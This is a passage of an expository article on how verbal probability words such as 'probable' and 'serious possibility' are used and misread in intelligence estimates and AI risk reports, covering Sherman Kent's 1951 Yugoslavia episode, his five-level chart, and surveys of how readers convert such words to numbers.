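# Verbal probability expressions in intelligence estimates and official AI risk reports

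## What an estimate says and what a reader needs from it

Verbal probability expressions are words and phrases for how likely something is, such as "unlikely", "probably" or "a realistic possibility". Intelligence agencies use them to state most of their forecasts, but readers attach very different numbers to the same word. Some governments have therefore drawn up official probability scales, which assign each expression a numerical range. Since 2023, governments, scientists and companies have published assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same vocabulary, though only some of these assessments use a scale. One reader can find such an assessment alarmist while another finds it dismissive. Their disagreement is partly about AI, but some of it may come from the wording, and telling the two apart requires knowing what an estimate contains.

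### Who writes estimates and who acts on them

An intelligence estimate is an assessment that goes beyond what its writers know for certain. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) apply the term "estimative intelligence" to any intelligence product that contains uncertain judgements. Their examples include the security of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and the risk that Iran will build nuclear weapons. Estimative language is the wording analysts use to express such judgements.

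The most prominent US product of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists providing NIEs to senior policymakers as one of its core missions in *What We Do*. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) describes the procedure. One or more analysts draft the estimate, senior officials from all the intelligence agencies coordinate it, sometimes at great length, and then the agency heads and the Director formally consider it. An agency that disagrees can put an alternative view in the text or a footnote, but the conclusions are the Director's official position. The estimate then goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

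Britain has a similar arrangement. The Joint Intelligence Organisation writes most national assessments, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, a body of senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses them for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and other senior officials. In both countries, an estimate has many authors who must agree on its wording, and most of its readers take no part in those discussions.

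### Facts and judgements

Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that oversaw the early NIEs, set out the basic distinction in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He imagines a briefing officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight over a foreign country. The officer says that the country has a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway and that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The officer adds that the country could easily lengthen the runways and make the field one of its strategic staging bases, and that it is "possible" that it will do so.

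The statement about the runway is as close to fact as intelligence gets, because the crew knew the aircraft's position and the camera recorded what was there. Somebody on the ground knows the airfield's purpose, but the briefer has to infer it from the aircraft on the field, which are all military, and the support area, which looks like those of known military installations. Kent thinks this evidence makes the conclusion about 90 per cent certain, so the briefer adds "almost certainly". Whether the runway will be extended may not be knowable yet, because the Blanks may not have decided. The briefer has almost no evidence and reasons from the logic of the situation. He calls the extension "possible", which commits him only to the view that it is neither certain nor out of the question, whereas "probably" would have committed him to a degree of likelihood.

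Most of the important passages in an estimate are judgements. Kent's explanation is that a state guards most carefully what other states most want to know about it. A reader who trusted only the facts, such as runway lengths, would learn very little about that state's intentions.

Kent wanted an NIE to make clear what its authors knew, what they had inferred, and how sure they were of each key statement. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) now sets a similar rule for American analysts, requiring them to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also treats successful communication as part of accuracy: the message a customer receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". A sound judgement therefore fails to meet the standard if a badly chosen word gives the customer a different message.

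### What a probability means for a single event

Kent's 90 per cent measures how strongly the briefer believes, given the evidence, that the airfield is military. It cannot be a property of the airfield, which either is military or is not. Degree of belief is the sense of probability that fits intelligence estimates, although philosophers disagree about what probability claims mean in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* includes "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" among the claims that need explaining.

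The probability someone should give for a settled fact depends on what they know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin that is flipped and immediately covered. The coin has already landed, yet the right probability for heads is 50 per cent. Someone who knew that the coin started heads up should say about 51 per cent, and someone who discovered that it had two heads should say 100 per cent.

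People who have studied the same evidence can still disagree about how likely something is. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. As Friedman (2019) recounts in *War and Chance*, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director said about 60 per cent, and teams ordered to be sceptical gave estimates as low as 30 or 40 per cent. Obama reportedly complained that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion".

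Some practitioners conclude that such judgements are too unreliable to be useful. Friedman replies that people who cannot judge the chances of success cannot call one policy better than another, so refusing to estimate would make most policy debates meaningless. This is a good argument that decision-makers need probabilities, but someone still has to check whether the ones they get are reliable.

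A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate was good. If a general gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. A researcher can learn more by looking at every battle that generals gave themselves a 70 per cent chance of winning and counting the victories. If the generals won about 70 per cent of these battles, their judgements were well calibrated.

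Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit produced over about six years against outcomes, and found them well calibrated. Where the forecasts erred, they tended to express too little certainty. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found far worse calibration in 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. The two findings are compatible because the Canadian forecasts came from analysts' day-to-day work, while the officials were answering a survey. Friedman presents their answers as evidence about intuition, not about finished assessments.

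Some scoring methods also reward analysts for hiding their doubt. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an analyst in spring 2012 who believes there is a 60 per cent chance that Bashar al-Assad will remain in power in Syria through the year. If she earns one point for naming the right outcome, she can expect 0.6 points by predicting that he stays. If she instead states both probabilities and earns whatever figure she gave to the outcome that occurs, her honest answer has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. She could still expect 0.6 by claiming to be certain that he stays. The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting research, removes this incentive by penalising the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports 60 per cent and 0.40 if she claims certainty.

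This arithmetic requires numbers. The Canadian study was possible because the forecasts paired words with numbers, as in "very unlikely [1/10]", an example Mandel later gave in Policy Options. When an event has no precedent, as with many of the worst outcomes in AI risk reports, a reader can check only how well the same forecasters have done on other questions.

### Likelihood, confidence and severity

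A reader deciding what to do needs to know three separate things: likelihood, analytic confidence and severity. Likelihood is how probable it is that a statement is true or that an event will happen. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines analytic confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations on which the likelihood rests. It has analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Severity is how bad the outcome would be.

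Each can change independently, as a hypothetical case shows. An agency is assessing whether a criminal group will disable the controls of a country's power grid within a year.

| New information | Likelihood | Analytic confidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original assessment) | about 30% | moderate | six-hour blackout in one city |
| The group recruits an engineer who knows the controls | about 60% | moderate | six-hour blackout in one city |
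| A second, independent source confirms the original account | about 30% | high | six-hour blackout in one city |
| Grid operators find that the failure would spread | about 30% | moderate | two-week national blackout |

The energy minister has a different reason to act in each case. The recruit makes an attack more likely than not, so better protection becomes urgent. The second source doesn't change the odds but weakens the argument for waiting for more intelligence. The operators' discovery may justify buying emergency generators, even though it doesn't make an attack more likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat the significance of a possibility as the product of its likelihood and its consequences. They call too much attention to the odds "consequence neglect" and too much attention to the stakes "probability neglect."

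Confidence is the hardest of the three to keep separate, because in ordinary speech "I'm confident it will happen" means that it probably will. But an analyst can have high confidence in a probability of one half, as with a fair coin. Agencies themselves have blurred the distinction. A 2007 NIE on Iran's nuclear programme included a note explaining the difference, but by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, its key judgements then used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was. No judgement in it came with both a likelihood and a confidence level. Analysts had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, and a reader could not tell whether the chance that it had was 20 per cent or 60 per cent.

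ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This helps, but the two are not fully independent. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, calls them "separate but not separable". In its examples, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is acceptable with moderate confidence, but a claim that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade is nonsensical with low confidence. Near-certainty needs strong evidence. The same must be true of "almost no chance", which means near-certainty that the event will not happen. Low confidence therefore fits most easily with likelihoods in the middle of the scale.

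### Words, numbers, or words with a range

A writer can express a likelihood in words alone ("unlikely"), as a number ("30 per cent"), or as a word with a numerical range ("unlikely, 20–45%"). Van der Bles and colleagues list nine ways of expressing uncertainty, from a full probability distribution to an explicit denial that any uncertainty exists, but the debate over estimates has mostly concerned these three.

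Intelligence estimates have usually expressed probability in words. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 of 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 (four per cent) gave any probability as a number, even counting phrases such as "close to even". The UK government argues for words because a figure like 55 per cent would look too precise for judgements that mostly do not rest on quantitative data. It gives the approximate numerical ranges for those words separately.

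Estimates given only in words can be misread. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and they replied that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to Friedman, the officer who wrote the report meant this as a warning and later said that the chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. Kennedy came to believe that they had endorsed the plan. A number would have prevented that mistake, but President Obama was given many numbers at the Abbottabad meeting and was still confused about what to do with them.

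### Alarmist and dismissive readings

Kennedy misread the estimate, whether or not the invasion was a good idea. The writer meant a 70 per cent chance of failure, and Kennedy understood a much smaller one. A dismissive reading takes the likelihood of a bad outcome to be lower than the writer meant, or treats a low likelihood as none. An alarmist reading takes the likelihood to be higher, or ignores it and attends only to the severity. In the power-grid case, where the agency means 30 per cent, a minister who hears "unlikely" and files the paper away has given it a dismissive reading, and a newspaper that reports only the blackout has given it an alarmist one. Kent saw that his own vocabulary could lead to dismissive readings. He observed in a note that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much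 more negative than he intends.

Both terms compare what the reader understood with what the writer meant, and leave open how large the danger really is. If the agency was wrong and the true chance was close to zero, the minister who shrugged still misread the paper. A critic who understands that the agency means 30 per cent, but thinks the figure should be 80, has read the paper correctly and disagrees with the agency about the danger, which better wording will not change.

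The comparison requires that the writer meant something definite. A committee can agree on a phrase while its members have different odds in mind, as Kent discovered among his colleagues in 1951. The phrase then has no single intended meaning to compare with a reader's interpretation.

The same difficulty affects official AI risk reports, which have three main sources. Governments write some, often through intelligence or cyber-security agencies, and commission others from panels of scientists. AI developers also write risk reports on their own models, and these count as official to the extent that governments and outside evaluators rely on them. An intelligence agency writing about AI can use the probability scale it already has. Scientists and companies don't have to use a scale, and when they call a catastrophe "unlikely" or a risk "low" without giving a range, a critic who accuses others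 of misreading them must first establish what they meant.

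## Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility" of 1951

Kent learned from an estimate about Yugoslavia how little a committee's agreement on a phrase can mean. Tito, the country's communist leader, had broken with Moscow in 1948. By early 1951, with war under way in Korea, American officials worried that the Soviet Union would try to overthrow Tito using its allies Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Albania, which the officials called the Satellites. Kent, a historian from Yale, was deputy head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, then a few months old. He also sat on its Board of National Estimates, which reviewed each National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) before the heads of the intelligence agencies approved it.

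### The wording of NIE 29-51

The chief of the estimates staff gave the Yugoslavia estimate "highest priority" in the memorandum that opened the work on 30 January, CIA's *NIE-29* (1951). (Kent later called the estimate NIE 29-51.) The wording of its main judgement then changed several times. A CIA draft of *NIE-29* dated 13 February said that the Satellites were capable of attacking that year and that "such a possibility cannot be overlooked", but that recent indications "neither prove nor disprove an intention" to do so. A week later, a CIA revision of *NIE-29* said that an attack "must be considered a serious possibility". On 2 March, CIA's *NIE-29 Yugoslavia Suggested Revision, Conclusions* (1951) called it "a real possibility", and the final text of 20 March returned to "serious". These drafts give no odds for either phrase, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

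The phrase "serious possibility" came in the last paragraph of the conclusions of NIE 29-51, which CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a paper from later that year, reproduces. The estimate first set out three possibilities. The Kremlin might expect the Satellites to win without drawing in the West. It might expect large-scale Western help for Tito, which would make an invasion costly and raise the risk of general war. Or it might be ready for general war and attack anyway. NIE 29-51 called it "impossible to determine which course the Kremlin is likely to adopt", but judged that the extent of the Satellites' preparations indicated that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

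The estimate's title, "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951", did not clarify what "serious possibility" meant. Marten van Heuven, a former national intelligence officer, wrote the introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *From "National Communism" to National Collapse* (2006), a collection of the declassified estimates on Yugoslavia. He found it curious that the title used the stronger word "probability" when the text used only "possibility". In a title, though, "probability" may simply mean "how likely".

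### What the board had meant

A few days after the estimate appeared, Kent spoke informally with the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the most important group of officials concerned with the problem. The chairman asked what odds the authors had meant by "serious possibility". Kent replied that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean odds "very considerably lower".

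Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board. Each had had somewhat different odds in mind. The lowest were about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. The disagreement shook Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. The estimate was the board's twenty-ninth NIE, and the two men wondered whether members had spent five months seeming to agree on judgements "with no real agreement at all".

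Kent gathered these figures informally and published them thirteen years later, so they are better evidence that the members disagreed than of how much. But even half that spread would have mattered. According to the February revision, Western arms might enable Yugoslavia to defeat a Satellite attack if they arrived well in advance. The case for sending them at once is much stronger if the chance of an attack is 80 per cent than if it is 20.

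The answers also make it hard to say whether the planners had misread the estimate. They took it too lightly if "serious possibility" meant 65 per cent, as Kent intended, but may have read it correctly if it meant 20 per cent, as one colleague intended.

CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which the agencies published on 4 May, reported more Soviet equipment in the Satellites, Bulgarian units moving towards the Yugoslav border and fiercer propaganda. It found that these developments did not warrant the conclusion that an attack would take place, but that they gave "added emphasis" to the March judgement. It repeated the phrase "serious possibility" despite Kent's discovery. A planner who had taken the phrase to mean 20 per cent in March could not have known whether the new figure was 25 or 50.

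No attack came, but that single outcome does not settle who on the board had been right. In January 1952 a further estimate called an attack "unlikely" in the coming year.

### From eleven phrases to five

Kent decided that the board had been trying to state odds and had done it badly. He thought odds could be expressed either in a bookmaker's numbers or in a looser set of words. The estimators had avoided the numbers and misused the words, so he and Foster set out to assign numerical odds to the words.

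They first chose 11 words or phrases that seemed to convey 11 different degrees of probability, and then attached odds to each. Kent calls this starting from the wrong end. Intelligence data were too inexact to justify such sharp distinctions between levels, and even if an analyst occasionally reached exact odds, no phrase could convey them exactly to the reader.

On their second attempt, they started with the numbers and allowed only five levels. Each level has a central value and a margin, worded as "give or take about" a number of percentage points. The table shows these as ranges and adds some of the synonyms that estimators had accepted by 1964.

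| Phrase | Central value | Margin | Range | Accepted synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 | 87–99% | virtually certain, highly likely, odds overwhelming |
| Probable | 75% | 12 | 63–87% | likely, we believe, we estimate |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 | 40–60% | chances a little better (or less) than even |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 | 20–40% | unlikely, improbable, we doubt |
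| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 | 2–12% | almost impossible, highly doubtful, some slight chance |

Certainty (100 per cent) and impossibility (0 per cent) are outside the five levels, and Kent called everything between them "the general area of possibility". The five ranges do not quite cover that area. "Almost certain" meets "probable" at 87 per cent, and "chances about even" meets "probably not" at 40. Since the margins are approximate, either phrase would do at those points. The gap between 60 and 63 per cent is trivial for the same reason. The gap between 12 and 20 per cent is more serious, because an analyst who puts the risk of an invasion at 15 per cent has no phrase for it and must choose between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

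The chart is also asymmetrical. It labels an 85 per cent chance of an attack "probable", but has no term for the equivalent 15 per cent chance of no attack.

The figures in Kent's note for readers do not quite match those in his chart. In the note, he defines "unlikely" as odds of about three to one against, or about a 25 per cent chance. Yet he also lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the chart puts at about 30 per cent. Both figures fit the range of 20–40 per cent, but Kent has given the same level two central values. His example is the sentence "It is unlikely that Castro will attempt to shoot down a U-2" (an American spy plane) before November 1965, which meant around a 25 per cent chance that he would try. Even "almost certain" that Castro would not try would have meant a chance of "say, 5 percent or less" that he would, where the chart has 7. Kent may have chosen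 25 per cent to mirror the 75 per cent of "probable", but he does not explain the choice.

These faults are small compared with the disagreement that the chart would have exposed in 1951. Kent's 65 per cent falls just inside "probable", and so does the 80 per cent of his most pessimistic colleague. The member who meant 20 per cent would have had to argue for "probably not". They could not all have accepted one phrase from the chart unless somebody changed his mind, and they would have discovered this before anyone else read the estimate.

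### "Possible", with no adjective

The chart works only where analysts have enough evidence to judge the odds, and Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible" for everything else. He gave the example of a ten-horse race in which one horse has only three legs. It is possible for that horse to win, although the odds against it are overwhelming. "Possible" therefore conveys no odds by itself, as in the briefer's remark about the runway. Kent thought this made the word useful, because secretive governments often leave estimators unable to say anything more exact about an important matter. A plain "possible" may then prompt the reader to make contingency plans, unless estimators have dulled his attention by using the word too often for unimportant matters.

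The first rule Kent and Foster adopted, before they drew up any chart, was that "possible" and its relatives must not take a modifier. This excludes "just possible", "a distinct possibility" and "a serious possibility". Kent accepted that people also use the word in conversation for low odds, anywhere below 40, 30 or 20 per cent. He disliked "remotely possible" for a chance under 5 per cent, but he thought its meaning clear. The serious trouble comes when an adjective raises those low odds by an unknown amount. One board member might have added a little for "serious" and arrived at 20 per cent, while another added much more and arrived at 80. "Serious" can also describe how bad an attack would be rather than how likely it is, an ambiguity Kent does not discuss.

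Under the rule, if the analysts could not determine what the Kremlin was likely to do, the Yugoslav estimate should have called an attack possible and stopped there. If they thought, as Kent did, that the odds favoured an attack, the estimate should have called it probable.

The rule's weakness is that a plain "possible" covers both a 2 per cent danger and a 70 per cent one, so a writer can use it to avoid a hard judgement. Kent meant the rule only for cases where nobody could assign odds. But he had himself given odds of 65 to 35 on a decision that, by his own account, the Soviets might not yet have made, so such cases may be rarer than he supposed.

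### Synonyms and doubled expressions

Kent did not expect writers to keep to five phrases, because he thought that would have imposed "intolerable restraints upon the prose". The list of accepted synonyms grew. He recalled that "we believe" came from General Walter Bedell Smith, the Director of Central Intelligence. "We estimate" followed, and by 1964 "we think", "we expect" and "we judge" were partly accepted. Kent hoped that there would not be many more, but he could not see who would tell a Director that his revision was not permissible.

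Verbs such as "we believe" created a problem of their own. If "we believe" means about 75 per cent and "likely" also means about 75 per cent, what does "we believe it likely" mean? Taken literally, a writer would have to multiply the two:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

If "we believe" and "likely" each mean odds of 3 to 1, multiplying them puts "we believe it is likely" at about 56 per cent, which Kent describes as odds worse than 3 to 2. On his chart the judgement would drop from "probable" to "chances about even". He thought the multiplication ridiculous, because writers hardly ever intend it. They add "we believe" because "it is likely" alone sounds too certain. He ruled that "likely" expresses the odds and the verb in front leaves them unchanged. He also wanted writers to avoid "it may be possible", which doubles an expression that has no odds attached.

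The habit was common in real estimates. NIE 48, an estimate of the risk of general war before the end of 1952, says "we believe it unlikely" that the Kremlin would deliberately start one (text in the State Department's *Likelihood of the Deliberate Initiation of Full-Scale War by the USSR*). Under Kent's ruling, that means a chance of about 25 or 30 per cent. A reader who took "we believe" as a sign of doubt would think war somewhat more likely than that.

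Other parts of the intelligence services had meanwhile given the same words different meanings, and Kent wrote, "We are in disarray." Photo-interpreters called an installation "possible" when its supposed function was more likely than any other they had considered, which Kent equated with his own "probable". Their "probable" matched his "almost certain", and they used "suspect" where he would have written "possible". Military attachés graded reports from 1 to 6, where 3 meant "possibly true" and fell in the middle of the scale of odds. A reader who received papers from several offices and applied Kent's chart to all of them would therefore have taken a photo-interpreter's "probable" military airfield to be less certain than the interpreter meant.

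### The poets and the mathematicians

The chart never became official. A few copies went up on office walls, CIA officers sometimes showed it on a slide at the war colleges, and a retired intelligence professional printed it in a book. Enthusiasts wanted it printed inside the back cover of every NIE, while other colleagues ignored it or laughed. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and turned to what he called a guerrilla strategy of nagging his associates. He wrote the idea up only in 1964, when a colleague consulted him about the survey that became Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. CIA editors who later reissued Kent's essay noted that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail", though they thought its general theme still important. Donald Steury, a CIA historian who introduced the collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*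 (1994), called the chart "a charmingly useless vocabulary structure" in an otherwise cogent discussion.

The opponents who slowed Kent down most had a reasoned case. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and he admitted that he meant "poets" to sound a little disapproving. By his account, they believed that a writer on speculative human affairs can communicate only in the broadest sense, and that if the reader gets the wrong message, "that is life". One of them told Kent that he was not a mathematician but more like the sociologists, who use artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision".

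R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, preferred phrases such as "good chance" and "real possibility". *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) recounts that Smith complained about the 2-to-1 and 50–50 odds in recent papers and told Kent that he was turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent answered that he would rather be a bookie than a poet, with an expletive that Davis leaves blank.

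Kent illustrates the dispute with an analyst who writes that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind, or that it is "distinctly possible" that somebody had just primed him. Kent would delete "well" and "distinctly". The poets would reply that the sentence then loses a flavour the writer wanted. Kent agrees, but says the flavour comes from the odds the words imply. The writer hints at "probably" because he could not defend it on the evidence, and Kent calls this fudging. The poets dared him to write something without any fudging.

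The poets' best argument was that poets are probably as common among the readers of estimates as among the writers, and that these readers will miss the precise meaning of a carefully defined "probable". A writer who tries to be exact may therefore fail where one who aims only at a general impression may succeed. Kent accepted this: "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

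He conceded a lot there, since the chart was meant to convey the writer's meaning to the reader. Experiments can test whether readers ignore definitions, but neither side had any. The chart would still have been useful to the board itself. Even if no State Department planner had ever looked at it, it would have shown the board in 1951 that its members disagreed.

### Why writers avoid commitment

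Kent blamed vague wording partly on the writers' wish to avoid being pinned down. He thought few estimates were impossible to make, but by convention nobody could write "It is impossible to estimate such and such" even about those. He imagined a customer who demands the number and type of China's long-range missiles several years ahead, flatters the analysts' expertise, and threatens to ask people who know far less. The analysts give in, but they surround their answer with "ifs" or label the paper "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of an estimate. Analysts once overprinted speculative tables about another country's future nuclear weapons in red, so that nobody would use the figures without the cautions.

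Kent worried about estimates that are difficult but not impossible, as most are. In these, the writer looks for an expression that sounds definite but relieves him of responsibility for what it conveys. "Serious possibility" is Kent's leading example. With "appears" and "seems", the writer leaves out who perceives the thing. With "suggests" and "indicates", he hides who drew the inference, and he almost never explains what prompted it. "Reportedly" on its own gives no evaluation of a report, although the reports that analysts handled every day ranged from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense. The Yugoslav sentence combined several such hedges: its writers *believed* that the preparations *indicated* that an attack *should be considered* a serious possibility.

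Committee drafting, as well as timidity, may explain the vague wording, because people who disagree can all sign a vague phrase. About twenty experts worked on the Yugoslav draft before the board and the agency heads approved it. "Serious possibility" could stay in the text without anyone being evasive, as long as each of them could read his own odds into it. Kent's remedy would work whether the cause was timidity or disagreement. He asked estimators to find the judgement that mattered most, think about it in terms of odds, choose a phrase from one of the five levels, and make the judgement "unmistakably ours".

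An analyst who did all this could still mislead the reader, as Kent notes in his footnote on the 30 per cent chance. Under the chart, the analyst should call such a chance "improbable" or "unlikely". Both words fall in the right range, but they draw attention to the possibility that something is not so, which makes the estimate sound more negative than the analyst means. Every synonym that Kent lists at this level has the same effect, although at the level below, around 7 per cent, he allows the more positive "some slight chance".

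Kent says there are many ways around the problem, all of which take a few more words. His note to readers uses one when it restates "unlikely" as about one chance in four of the thing "HAPPENING", in capitals. But the note accompanied the chart, which never appeared in the back of the NIEs, so a policymaker who read that a danger was "unlikely" had the word without the odds.

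## What readers hear: experiments from 1964 to 2025

The poets told Kent that readers would miss the exact meaning of a carefully defined "probable". Researchers have since asked intelligence analysts, military officers, doctors, students and members of the public to turn such words into numbers. The average answers of different groups are fairly close, but individuals within each group differ widely, and one person may give the same word different numbers when the subject changes. Some words also lead readers towards a decision, whatever numbers the readers give them.

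### Surveys of analysts and officers

Wark's 1964 survey covered both writers and readers of intelligence. He sent a questionnaire to the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Office of Estimates and five CIA offices, and a simpler version to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He received answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The full version listed 41 expressions without context. For each one, people marked the chances in 100, in steps of 10 from 0 to 100, or "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit.

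Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 per cent of people answered within 10 points of the most common figure and fewer than 20 per cent rejected the question. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met both conditions. The table shows four that did and three that did not.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
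|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Some slight chance | 10 | 77% | 10 | 79% |
| Believe | 70 | 55% | 70 | 54% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate, "serious possibility" still had no settled meaning. The analysts' answers formed two separate peaks, and Wark put the significant range at 25 to 95 per cent. Even the expressions that passed met only a lenient test, which allowed a window of 20 percentage points. One analyst in five did not place "unlikely" between 10 and 30 per cent.

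In Wark's table, policy officers gave lower figures than analysts mostly at the top of the scale, although he reported that their figures were consistently lower. They were 10 points lower on "highly likely" (80 against 90) and "undoubtedly" (90 against 100), but the two groups gave the same most common answer for "unlikely", and the policy officers were higher on "serious possibility".

Wark ran the survey informally, and admitted that supervisors' attitudes or collusion within an office could have biased it. Only one of the 303 people who replied thought that no number suited any of the expressions, but Wark suspected that many who disliked numbers had not returned the form.

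A better-known exercise had far fewer participants, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They saw sentences containing different probability words and translated each word into a number. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, credit the exercise to Kent, though his 1964 essay does not mention it. The officers largely agreed on some words but gave widely different numbers for others. The sample is too small to show how officers in general read a word, but the Mauboussins got similar results from a larger survey of people outside intelligence and science.

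Both exercises presented words largely out of context. In 1982, Ruth Beyth-Marom tested whether real reports make them clearer, using a group of professional political forecasters. According to *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, a research review by Budescu and Wallsten (1995), the forecasters gave numbers for 14 common expressions, first in isolation and then inside paragraphs from reports that their own organisation had published. They disagreed more about most of the expressions when they read them in the paragraphs.

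Beyth-Marom suggested several reasons. The forecasters may have interpreted other vague terms in the paragraphs, such as "hostile activities", differently. They may also have given their own opinion of the event instead of interpreting the probability word, or let their feelings about the outcome affect the number.

Wark had tried something similar with 17 sentences from intelligence documents, after changing the names of people and countries. Agreement among analysts fell from 90 per cent for "probably" alone to 71 per cent for "probably" in a sentence about an economy, but for "believe" it rose from 55 per cent alone to 76 per cent in a sentence. Context moved the most common answers by no more than 10 points, even where it changed how many analysts agreed.

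Wark also asked about words for time and quantity. Of the respondents, 19 per cent took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30 per cent two to four, and 34 per cent two to five. So two officials who agree that "likely" means 70 per cent can still have different periods in mind when they read that a coup is likely in the next few years.

### Steady averages and scattered readers

*Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) reports a study outside government in which 188 people gave a number for each of 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the numbers for opposite phrases did not always add up to 100 per cent. "Quite likely" was put at 79 per cent and "quite unlikely" at 11, rather than 21.

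Wark's analysts had shown the same asymmetry, putting "likely" at 70 per cent and "unlikely" at 20. An analyst who writes that an attack is unlikely therefore conveys about a 20 per cent chance of one, but about 30 per cent if she writes that the country is likely to escape attack.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, gathered the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies. Most of the participants were students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts, yet the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule that adding "very" or a negation such as "un-" about halves an expression's distance from the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70 per cent, which is 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" should be 15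 points short, at 85. Lichtenstein and Newman's figures fit the rule for negations, since "quite likely" is 21 points from certainty and "quite unlikely" is 11 points from impossibility.

The exception was "possible", which meant different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives a range of 17 to 89 per cent for it, with an average of 42. Kent wanted an unmodified "possible" to imply no odds. Across a readership it comes close to that, although each reader may take it to mean a quite definite probability.

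Mosteller and Youtz concluded that the averages might be steady enough to codify in an official list of words with agreed numbers. They cited studies in which meanings had stayed stable over 20 years. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a later online survey, also found very little change since the 1950s.

But group averages can match even when the readers within each group disagree. If half of a committee takes a phrase to mean 20 per cent and the other half takes it to mean 80, the average is 50. A second committee that splits the same way has the same average, so a table of averages would show that the two committees match but not that each is divided.

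Individuals interpret the same phrase very differently. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites a study in which people's numbers for "not certain" ranged from 5 to 70 per cent. Budescu and Wallsten list studies of US Army personnel, psychology students and staff, and children aged 9 to 15, all of which found that people differed far more from each other than from their own earlier answers. Some people also ranked the phrases in different orders, so differences in how they use numbers cannot be the only cause. People agree most on phrases near the ends of the scale and around 50 per cent (such as "even odds"), and least on those in between, such as "likely" and "unlikely".

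People also choose very different words to express probabilities. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people came up with 111 phrases for 11 probabilities. Dhami and Wallsten had people arrange their own phrases from least to most probable, and found that phrases at the same rank had similar meanings even when the words differed. In a 1991 study by Robert Hamm, people agreed more about what 19 phrases meant when they saw them in order of probability than when they saw them in random order.

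Readers tend to underestimate how much their interpretations differ. In 1988, Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen asked doctors to state, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90 per cent of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65 per cent. Budescu and Wallsten refer to an "illusion of communication". A reader who is sure that everyone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent has no reason to ask the writer what the word means.

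### Membership functions

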